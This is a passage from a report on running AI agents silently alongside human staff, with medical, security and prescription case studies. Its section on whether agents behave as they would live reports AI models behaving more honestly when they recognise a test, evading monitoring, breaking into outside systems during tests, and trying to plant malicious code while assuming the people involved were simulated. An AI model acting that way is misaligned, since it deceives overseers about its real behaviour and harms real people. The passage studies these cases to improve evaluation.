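The other design gives the agent the complaint and lets it plan the whole case alone. Reviewers can then follow the consequences of its mistakes to the end. But the agent may ask the customer something that the employee never asked, such as whether they would prefer a new kettle. Nobody knows what the real customer would have replied, so the organisers need a simulated customer, which can be another language model. If the simulated customer says yes, the agent sends a kettle instead of paying a refund, and its disagreement with the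 employee is the result of an invented reply. Organisers can base the simulated customer on the real correspondence, and they should mark every case where the agent relied on a reply that the real customer never gave.

A simulation is a fairer test of an agent if people are tested in it too. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) put an agent through four emergency scenarios in a realistic medical simulator. They compared it with more than 14,000 runs by medical students and with an expert emergency physician, and found that the agent could stabilise patients and solve complex cases. The students treated the same simulated patients, so an unrealistic patient would have affected them as well as the agent. The study wasn't a shadow run, because it didn't compare the agent's actions with what anybody did for a real patient.

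### How small errors compound

Researchers who train machines to imitate people have studied the weakness of the first design for years. A program that learns to steer from a good driver's example is trained only on the positions that a good driver reaches. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, the camera view is one that was not in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake and go further off course.

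*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case for a program that learns to imitate an expert and then acts alone. If the program has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step in the situations the expert reaches, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. If it stayed in those situations, it would make Tε mistakes on average.

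Suppose an agent proposes each step from the point the employee has reached, and 1% of its proposals are wrong. If the agent acted on its own and always recovered by the next step, 100 cases of ten steps each would contain about 10 mistakes. If its first mistake in a case made every later step wrong too, they would contain about 53. For cases of 20 steps, the figures would be about 20 and 197. Doubling the length of a case would therefore almost quadruple the mistakes if the agent never recovered, but organisers relying on the step-by-step comparison would expect only twice as many.

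This is a worst case, and language-model agents have usually learned from far more than one group of employees, so they may cope better with unfamiliar situations. Ross and colleagues also show that the total damage grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of steps, if researchers measure the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and recovering from each mistake adds only limited damage. In the refund case, much therefore depends on whether the agent notices an overpayment, which the first design can't show.

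Their remedy is a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add these answers to the training data, retrain the program and repeat. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a car-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition.

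Organisers can use the idea to test an agent without retraining it. The agent works through the whole refund case on a copy of the company's systems. An employee who hasn't seen the case then reads the record up to a chosen point, perhaps just after the agent has paid $80, and writes down what they would do next. Comparing this with the agent's next step shows whether the agent responds sensibly to its own mistake. The drawback is the extra employee time, since no employee would otherwise have dealt with a situation that only the agent created.

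### Why final results often compare better than steps

An agent that matches the employee on most steps will still often differ on at least one step of a long case. If each step independently has a 95% chance of matching, the chance that all steps match in a ten-step case is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Agreement per step | All 5 steps match | All 10 steps match | All 20 steps match |
|---|---|---|---|
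| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In practice, mismatches probably cluster in difficult cases, so more cases will match completely. With 95% agreement over ten steps, the share of complete matches could be anywhere from 50%, if no case has more than one mismatch, to 95%, if the mismatches all fall in the same few cases. Organisers should therefore count the cases that match completely.

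If an agent matches the employee on 95% of steps, a run of 1,000 ten-step cases produces 500 mismatched steps, spread over about 400 cases if the mismatches are independent. Many will be trivial. For example, if the agent reads the refund policy before opening the order and the employee does the reverse, two steps differ but nothing important has changed.

It often makes more sense to compare the final state, meaning what has changed in the world once the case is closed. For the kettle, this includes how much money went to which account, how the company's records describe the order, and any promises made in the email. The matching rules for single decisions, such as a margin for amounts, can then be applied to each item.

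The same approach suits searches, since two people looking for the same thing seldom type the same queries. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for the online profiles of ten medical researchers. A person searched separately for the same researchers, without AI for five of them and with a chatbot's help for the other five. The team then pooled all the profiles found and checked each against its source. The agent found nearly as large a share of the pool as the human searches did. But this method can't detect profiles that every search missed, because they never enter the pool.

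An agent can also match the final state by luck. An agent that never checks whether a customer has already been credited will still pay the right refund to everyone who hasn't been. An agent could also reach the right result in an unacceptable way, such as by opening other customers' files. Organisers can deal with both problems by writing a short list of steps the agent must take and must never take, and flagging any case that breaks the list, even if the refund matches.

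### Letting the agent use tools

A shadow run usually has to let the agent read live records, because an agent that can't look anything up will soon get stuck. Its writes (actions that change something) must not reach the real systems, so the organisers either record them or send them to a safe copy.

Some reads have effects too. Opening a message can mark it as read, and a web search can send a customer's name to another company. The organisers should check each tool and treat any read that might have effects as a write.

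Recording a write without carrying it out can also mislead the agent. If the agent issues a $60 refund and then checks the account, it won't find the refund. It may then issue the refund again or tell the customer that the payment failed. Either would look like a mistake in the agent's judgement, even though the shadow run caused it. A safe copy avoids this because the refund changes the balance there.

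GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more freedom, describes two kinds of trial. In staged mode, the workflow shows what it would do and people inspect the proposals, which is usually enough when the main worry is poor decisions. In what GitHub calls shadow evaluation, the workflow carries out its writes on a safe target outside the live system. This tests for execution problems, such as an agent having the wrong permissions or two agents working at once and refunding the same order twice.

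GitHub uses the term "staged" for a shadow run that only logs the agent's proposals. A company that wants to compare an agent's judgement with its employees' can often start with this kind of run, and move to a safe copy if cases depend on the results of earlier writes.

GitHub also recommends storing each prediction at the moment of the decision, since reconstructing it later from logs is unreliable. If the record changes afterwards, the organisers should note whether a person or a program changed it. Otherwise another program's automatic correction could be mistaken for an employee's decision.

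Some companies already restrict their agents in similar ways. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial between April and November 2025. One team's agent investigated faults in live software but could only write reports for engineers. Other teams checked an agent's changes in an isolated environment before allowing them. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

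The safe copy has to be built so that nothing the agent does in it can affect the real world, whatever the agent has been told. A refund agent, for example, needs a login that cannot move real money. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the first search had missed some transcripts with internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) had a similar incident in its own testing and concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not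 the model behaves as expected.

### HemaGuide's month alongside a cancer board

The clearest example of an agent in a properly silent trial comes from Heidelberg University Hospital in Germany. The agent, HemaGuide, recommends treatment for blood cancers. It reads the documents that doctors prepare for the hospital's tumour boards, chooses one of three procedures according to the type of case, looks up guidelines, similar past patients or research papers, and writes a recommendation. Because it doesn't need to question anyone, it could handle whole cases in the trial without simulated replies.

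*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-month trial in which HemaGuide processed each case the day before the board met, and the board decided without seeing its answer. The researchers left out 28 of the 92 consecutive cases, for example because the file lacked a clear diagnosis or the board had followed a clinical trial's treatment. HemaGuide and the board agreed on 53 of the remaining 64, or 82.8%. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 90%.

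A recommendation counted as agreement if it scored at least 8 out of 10. Two blood specialists gave up to four points for the drugs, two for the aim of treatment, and four for adapting doses and risks to the patient. A third specialist settled their differences. A recommendation could lose half the points for dosing and risk and still count as agreement, so a hospital most worried about overdoses would want a separate rule for doses.

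The researchers classed four of the 11 disagreements (36.4%) as alternative regimens, an acceptable variation in which HemaGuide proposed a different treatment that also followed the guidelines. Their other categories included too much treatment, too little treatment, a missed reason to avoid a drug, and a wrong cancer stage. None of the 11 involved an invented drug or medical fact.

Because the researchers treated the board's decision as correct, those labels don't show that HemaGuide was wrong in the other seven cases. If the board had overlooked a better treatment, HemaGuide's proposal could have been labelled "too much". The researchers acknowledge that boards differ and recommend that independent experts judge such cases in future.

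Another reason the 53 agreements are hard to interpret is that HemaGuide draws on more than 2,000 past cases from the same hospital's boards, so it can pick up their habits, good and bad. It did almost as well on 555 older cases from a hospital in Munich, agreeing with 81.8% of the board's decisions, which suggests it wasn't merely copying Heidelberg. But nobody looked for mistakes that the agent and the boards shared.

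Comparing only the final recommendation also doesn't show which step went wrong. To find out what each part of the agent contributed, Zoller and colleagues ran 15 cases through 11 versions with different parts switched on. The language model alone matched the board in none, and the full agent matched it in 13. With guideline flowcharts alone, the agent got all the simple cases right but only 20% of the advanced ones. Organisers could investigate a disagreement the same way, by rerunning the case with one part removed or corrected.

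### Doctronic's 500 visits

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI called Doctronic with clinicians, and reviewers judged who was right. Doctronic interviews patients by text and writes a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, using more than 100 smaller agents with different tasks. The study looked back at 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. In each visit, a real patient answered Doctronic's questions and then talked to a clinician by video.

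OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the two notes for each visit. It found that the main diagnosis matched in 81% of visits and that the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. A physician then reviewed 97 visits in which GPT-4 had found that the diagnoses differed.

| Physician's verdict | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI's note better | 35 | 36.1% |
| Clinician's note better | 9 | 9.3% |
| Same diagnosis after all | 36 | 37.1% |
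| Impossible to tell | 17 | 17.5% |

GPT-4 mistakenly counted more than a third of the disagreements, often because the clinician had written something vague. For example, it treated "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis" (a viral sore throat) as different diagnoses. Without those 36 visits, the diagnoses differed in about 12% of visits instead of 19%. The physician preferred the AI's note in 57% of the remaining disagreements and the clinician's in 15%.

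The AI's apparently large lead isn't good evidence that it was the better doctor. All the authors own shares in Doctronic. Only one physician reviewed the disagreements, and that physician could soon tell which notes were the AI's. The physician was also judging written notes, and the clinicians often wrote little more than "see intake", meaning the AI's own interview. A clinician who made a sound decision but wrote a short note could easily have lost.

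The clinicians received the AI's note before each visit, so the comparison wasn't silent either. They could have copied its mistakes, and the physician reviewed only the disagreements. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may have influenced the clinicians and that the study measured agreement, not accuracy.

One of the published examples also casts doubt on the 99.2%. For a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat, the AI thought a virus was the most likely cause and advised testing for strep, a bacterial infection, before giving antibiotics. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it. GPT-4 rated the two plans as compatible, although one began with a test and the other with treatment. Someone overseeing the use of antibiotics would probably have counted that as a disagreement. The clinician also used a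 fact that was missing from the AI's note, and in this case the reviewing physician thought neither note was better.

### Security alerts

Companies also use agents to sort security alerts. Most alerts are harmless, but an analyst has to gather evidence from several systems before closing one. Elastic, which sells software for this work, reports that its own agents' verdicts now match the reason its analysts gave for closing a case 92% of the time, up from about 60%. The company kept the same language model but gave the agents more information, including instructions for each type of alert and the analysts' decisions on similar alerts from the past 30 days.

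The extra information may well have made the agents more accurate, but some of the rise could also come from analysts following the agents. The analysts can see the agents' verdict before they decide, and a button marked "Close Case: AI Correct" lets them agree with one click. The early figure was probably closer to an independent comparison than the later one, because the analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries when the agents were often wrong.

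The agents' instructions also tell them to treat the analysts' past decisions as correct. An agent can therefore score well by learning what analysts usually do, including their mistakes. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has raised 50 alerts, 48 of them false alarms. An agent that called all 50 false alarms would match a perfect analyst 96% of the time but miss both real threats. Elastic could get a better measure by hiding the agents' verdicts from analysts on a random sample of alerts and reporting the matches separately for real threats and false alarms.

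In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tested an agent on eight real alerts at a university. Two researchers working as junior analysts handled each alert twice, once by hand and once with the agent. The agent saved time on seven alerts and cut the total from about 105 minutes to 68. Nearly all of the saving came from the four alerts the researchers had first handled by hand. On the four where they used the agent first, the totals were about 40 minutes with it and 42 without. A person who has already investigated a case is quicker the second time, and also would not be an independent check on the agent.

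### How little has been adjudicated

Researchers have published judgments of who was right when the agent and the human disagreed for very few shadow runs of agents. None of these four comparisons both hid the agent's output and included such judgments.

| Comparison | Did staff decide without the agent's output? | Did anyone judge who was right? |
|---|---|---|
| HemaGuide (Zoller and colleagues) | Yes | No, the board's decision counted as correct |
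| Doctronic (Hayat and colleagues) | No | Yes, one physician reviewed 97 visits |
| Company security alerts (Elastic) | No | No, the analyst's decision counted as correct |
| University security alerts (Banstola and colleagues) | Only on half of the alerts | No, the study measured time |

Many companies don't compare their agents with people. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human workers, and 26% saw no meaningful alternative to compare it with. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. Some companies may run shadow comparisons and keep the results private. Organisers therefore can't look up what share of an agent's disagreements with people are likely to be the agent's errors. The medical figures cover single decisions, so they are a poor guide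 to a task like a ten-step refund.

### Whether the agent behaves as it would live

A shadow run is useful only if the agent would do the same things when its actions count, and a model that suspects a test might act differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

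According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. Situational awareness includes recognising a test, but a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 tries to measure this effect on behaviour by looking at the model's internal activity. Cheema notes that the report links the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, up from 36% for another recent Claude model. But the report gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

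A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same change lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. If a refund agent reacted in the same way, a shadow run that it recognised as a test would make it look more honest than it is.

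An agent can also behave worse when it thinks a situation is simulated. In AISI's July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. A refund agent that cheats a customer it believes is simulated could also cheat a real customer it mistakes for a simulated one.

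Shadow runs are harder for an agent to recognise than most tests, because the cases are real and arrive in the ordinary way. The agent might still notice that its refunds never appear in the account, that customers answer suspiciously fast, or that its instructions mention a trial. Organisers can remove these clues by giving the agent the same instructions and tool responses as in live use, and a safe copy of the system that updates properly.

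The organisers can also test for the problem by running a sample of cases twice, with a sentence added to one version saying that it is a test. If the agent acts differently, its ordinary shadow results may not predict its live behaviour. If it acts the same, that is only mildly reassuring, because it may have suspected a test in both versions. The organisers would then have to compare its shadow results with its first live cases, run under close supervision.

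## Acting on disagreements and ending the silent period

Suppose the patient with the chest infection really is allergic to penicillin, and the doctor has just prescribed amoxicillin. The AI has logged doxycycline because of the old letter, but nobody treating her can see the log. If a reviewer reads the case a week later, the patient will already have taken the amoxicillin.

A case in Nairobi shows how withholding an AI's advice during a silent period can harm patients. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinician thought he had a cold. An AI tool called AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate and advised her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The clinician could see the tool's advice, and she said the boy would have gone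 home without it.

### When to break the silence

One view is that nobody should tell clinicians during the silent period when the AI disagrees with them, because the AI is unproven and a false alarm could lead a doctor to abandon the right treatment. Patients also get the same care they would have had without the test. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which AI Consult ran for about half of the clinicians without showing them its output. The ethics committee did not require extra consent from patients, partly because the research did not change their care.

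The opposite view is that anyone who knows a patient is in danger must warn somebody, even if the patient is in a study. Applying this rule to every alert would turn the shadow run into an ordinary alarm system. In the main period of the Nairobi study, about 40% of visits in the unseen group ended with a red alert, the tool's most serious kind. That is roughly 4,500 visits in seven weeks, or about 90 a day. Some of those alerts were probably about poor notes, since even missing vital signs could trigger one.

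The two views differ most over whether organisers may leave the log unread. If nobody reads it, nobody knowingly leaves a patient in danger. But the organisers chose not to look, and checking the worst cases might have taken little effort. The strength of this objection depends on how often the flags are right. If real dangers are as rare among them as in the Dutch check of chest X-rays, checking every flag immediately would take staff away from other patients. If more than half are real, as in the check of urgent CT scans, leaving them unchecked is much harder to defend.

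As a workable compromise, a clinician outside the treating team can check a short list of dangers as they arise and warn the doctor only if the danger is real. The list should cover serious harm that somebody can still prevent and that the clinician can confirm quickly. The deadlines in this table are only examples.

| When harm could occur | Example | Who checks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy | On-call pharmacist or doctor | 15 minutes, and before the first dose if possible |
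| Within days or weeks | An infant's raised heart rate that nobody has explained | Senior clinician | The next day |
| No harm expected | Doxycycline instead of amoxicillin, where either is suitable | The usual reviewers | With the other disagreements |

The middle row is included because the alert about the boy's heart was yellow, the tool's middle level, and a rule for only red alerts would not have covered his case.

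The software should send a case to the checker only after the doctor has recorded a decision, because an earlier warning would leave no independent decision to compare with the AI's. The checker then phones the doctor and points out the letter about the allergy, without mentioning the AI. The doctor can verify the letter in a minute and learns little about how good the AI is. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases a day, 161 are disagreements. If a tenth of those could be serious, the checker has 16 cases a day, which take 80 minutes at five minutes each. Finding someone to cover nights may be harder.

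Breaking the silence barely affects the comparison of decisions, because the log already contains both original choices. It changes what happens to the patient, so organisers should mark the case in any analysis of outcomes rather than drop it. In these cases the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, so dropping them would make the doctors look better than they were. Repeated calls could also change how doctors work. Some may check allergies more carefully, and others may start to rely on the calls.

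The organisers should also decide in advance what would end the silence for everyone. For example, if the checker confirms five serious dangers in a month, an independent board could decide whether the run should continue. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) describes a board of this kind in a later trial of AI Consult. The board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial.

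### Repairing the cause

After reviewers decide who was wrong, somebody has to find out why. If the AI chose amoxicillin because it can't read scanned letters, the developers should fix the AI. If the doctor missed the letter because it was in a folder that nobody opens, the hospital should display allergies where doctors will see them. And if the letter never reached the file, the hospital has to fix how letters get filed, because retraining the AI or the doctor won't help.

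Penda Health, which runs the Nairobi clinics, had to change both its AI and its clinicians' habits. AI Consult recommended tests that the clinics could not do, so Penda rewrote the tool's instructions. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine, too late to use the AI's advice, so Penda coached them to write them during the visit.

How people correct an AI can also suggest what to fix. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording work that people and AI agents share. When a person changes an agent's draft, the record can show whether they kept the agent's decision or replaced it. If people mostly keep the decision and change the wording, the agent's writing needs work, but if they often replace the decision, the problem is its judgement.

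Developers may also want to train the AI on the results of the run. The easiest method is to train it to do whatever the doctors did. But in the run where the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the doctors in 5%, an AI that learned to copy the doctors perfectly would no longer disagree with them, and its error rate would rise to 5%.

Training on adjudicated answers avoids most of this. The next table shows how many wrong answers the training data would contain in the run of 10,000 two-option cases, assuming reviewers judge every disagreement correctly.

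| Answers used for training | Independent errors | More joint errors |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors' decisions | 500 | 500 |
| The doctors' decisions, corrected after review | 10 | 100 |

In the remaining errors, the AI and the person agreed on a wrong answer. Reviewing a sample of their agreements would catch only a few of these errors, though those few might reveal a cause that the others share.

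When the AI's action and the person's were both reasonable, the developers should accept either one. Otherwise, the AI will learn a local habit as if it were a rule. Shahid and colleagues warn against assuming that people's corrections are right, since reviewers can be rushed or biased. The developers should keep some adjudicated cases out of the training data and use them for testing. The retrained AI then needs a new shadow run.

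### Deciding how much authority to give

CHAP, still a draft, defines three levels of authority for an agent. The lowest is shadow mode. In trial mode, the system can deliver the agent's output, but people review every result. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines which results people review. One example policy requires full review of any case that is high-risk or in which the agent's confidence is below 0.70.

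The draft also gives example conditions for moving up a level. The agent must have completed a minimum number of tasks with no critical incidents or policy breaches. People must have overridden or rejected its work no more often than a set limit. The share of cases it declines to decide must fall within an expected range, which would stop an agent from passing by avoiding all the hard cases. People in specified roles must approve the move. CHAP leaves the numbers to each organisation.

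A record of no serious errors means little unless reviewers have checked enough cases. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000.

A low override rate is also ambiguous. Either the agent has improved or reviewers have stopped looking closely. In shadow mode there are no overrides to measure, because staff can't see the AI's output. Organisers should therefore count the AI errors that reviewers confirmed, including any from the agreement sample. High agreement with staff is not a substitute, since the AI may share their mistakes.

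Organisers should make this decision separately for each type of case. A hospital might let an AI renew blood-pressure tablets for stable patients while doctors continue to prescribe for pregnant patients. Each type needs its own limit on serious errors and its own set of reviewed cases, because organisers can learn very little about how the AI chooses antibiotics from 3,000 error-free renewals of blood-pressure tablets.

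### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing limits of this kind with Doctronic, the company behind the 500-visit comparison. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a 12-month pilot. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Complex or worrying cases go to a physician, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

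In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they go to the pharmacy, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Medical Economics (2026) reported a stricter rule of 250 reviewed decisions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average only 1.3 patients per drug.

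Utah has a similar pilot with another company, Legion, and this one has explicit pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI and a physician to agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second, with trivial disagreements counting the same as dangerous ones.

Passing both stages would not show that the AI is safe. If it made a dangerous renewal once in every 500 requests, there would be a 61% chance of none in the first 250 requests and an 8% chance of none in all 1,250. If 99.5% of requests were suitable for renewal, an AI that approved everything would probably pass. Doctronic's monthly reports must count accepted and denied requests separately, so they would at least show if the AI never refused a request.

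The first stage is trial mode in CHAP's terms, not a shadow run, because the physician is approving a renewal that the AI has already proposed. A physician who approves too readily would raise the agreement rate and help the AI pass.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The office knew of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analysis had rated the risk from disagreements as minor-to-moderate at most. The pilot had not yet produced robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, which a comparison on ordinary patients might never reveal.

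Utah's medical board has been more worried. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce told the board in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician approved every renewal in the first phase. Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported that in July the board wanted the pilot stopped. The article said the AI renewed prescriptions without a doctor, which does not match the state's account of the first phase. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah had waived the state rules that blocked the pilot, and that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

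In October, Utah added three pilots to the programme, including one in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots that month. Issuing a first prescription involves a diagnosis and a choice of treatment, so even an excellent record on renewals would be weak evidence that an AI can do it safely.

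### What happens once people see the output

When people begin to see an AI's answers, they adopt many of them, but selectively. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had three professors and ten trainees diagnose 100 ear images, first alone and then, three months later, with the AI's answers shown. In the first session, 499 of the 1,300 diagnoses differed from the AI's. In the second, the clinicians adopted the AI's answer in 395 of those cases (79.2%) and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

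By these counts, in the 499 disagreements the clinicians adopted at least 84% of the AI's correct answers and at most a third of its wrong ones, so they were clearly using some judgement. But they adopted 16 wrong answers, so 16 errors that showed up as disagreements in the first comparison would have looked like agreement in the second.

Some of the changes had nothing to do with the AI. In 33 cases, a clinician first gave the correct diagnosis, which matched the AI's, and then switched to a wrong one. The fixed order of the sessions makes it hard to separate the AI's effect from the effect of practice. The images were also unusual, because the researchers had excluded completely normal ears and any image on which two experts disagreed.

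Deference can also grow with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed an AI for lung clots through five years of use in a large hospital system. Radiologists at first rejected about 30% of the clots it reported, but by the second year they rejected only about 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have become less careful, and the researchers can't tell which. The deference was not uniform, since some radiologists still rejected half of the reported clots while others accepted nearly all of them. Anyone who judged the AI by its disagreement rate would have thought it had improved dramatically, although its core functions had stayed the same.

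People may also check one kind of AI answer more carefully than another. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw verdicts from Microsoft's agent, including a few that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Agent's planted mistake | Analysts who saw the verdict and made the same mistake | Analysts without the agent who made the same mistake |
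|---|---|---|
| Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Called a malicious email harmless | 46% | 17% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance, so there is no clear sign that analysts accepted the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. In the second row, analysts who saw the verdict missed almost three times as many of the threats that the agent had wrongly labeled "not malicious". It was reasonable for them to trust "not malicious" verdicts more than "malicious" ones, because the researchers had told them that 95% of the former were correct, compared with 80% of the latter.

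### Penda Health's two studies

Penda tested AI Consult both hidden from clinicians and visible to them. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check notes as clinicians wrote them. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could open, and red for a warning the clinician had to acknowledge. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians in 15 clinics access to the tool and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

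At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert in both groups, so Penda could tell from the hidden log that seeing the alerts was making little difference. It coached the clinicians who could see the alerts and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share then fell to 20% in that group and stayed at 40% in the other.

That fall measures how often clinicians agreed with the AI, and Penda was actively encouraging them to agree. For a more independent measure, 108 physicians rated 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians who could see the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between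 0.22 and 0.29.

The ratings also show that a green signal is weak evidence of correct treatment. The physicians found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the tool's last signal about treatment was red, and in 33.6% of those where it was green. Even allowing for the physicians' inconsistency, many of the visits that AI Consult marked green probably had treatment errors.

The later trial tested whether patients did better when their clinicians used AI Consult. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. This time, the tool was off for the comparison group. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

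Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit for patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction. One of the researchers told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

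Expert reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who used the tool. But clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of that improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care.

These clinicians also often departed from the tool's advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. In 716 cases, the experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Ignoring an AI's advice is therefore not good evidence that someone checked it carefully.

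### Keeping some cases unaided

Once staff see the AI's output all the time, the organisers lose the independent decisions that made the comparison useful. They can keep some of these by having staff decide a random share of cases without seeing the output. The software should choose the cases, because staff might pick the easy ones. If the AI already acts alone, a person has to decide the sampled cases before the AI does.

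Patients in these cases can still benefit from the AI. The doctor can record a decision, see the AI's answer and then change the prescription if necessary, much as radiologists in the German screening study read each mammogram before seeing any alert. The organisers compare the AI's answer with the doctor's first decision, but the patient receives the final prescription.

If people decide 2% of 1,000 daily cases unaided, that gives 20 cases a day, or 400 in a month of 20 working days. If the true disagreement rate is 16%, a month's estimate will usually fall between about 12% and 20%. That is precise enough to notice a sudden failure, but the organisers would need to combine several months of results to notice a slow decline. They can sample the more dangerous types of case more heavily, provided they weight the results to correct for this.

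The phishing trial suggests what an unaided sample could add. Microsoft's agent normally closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to an analyst, so nobody would notice any malicious ones it missed. Suppose analysts check 200 of those emails, ten of which are malicious. At the rates Bono measured, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Analysts see the agent's verdict | Analysts do not see it |
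|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 5 | 8 |
| Harmless emails flagged by mistake | 27 | 67 |
| Flags for a further reviewer to read | 32 | 75 |

The unaided analysts find more of the agent's misses but also raise many more false alarms, so the organisers have to budget for adjudication as well as the analysts' time.

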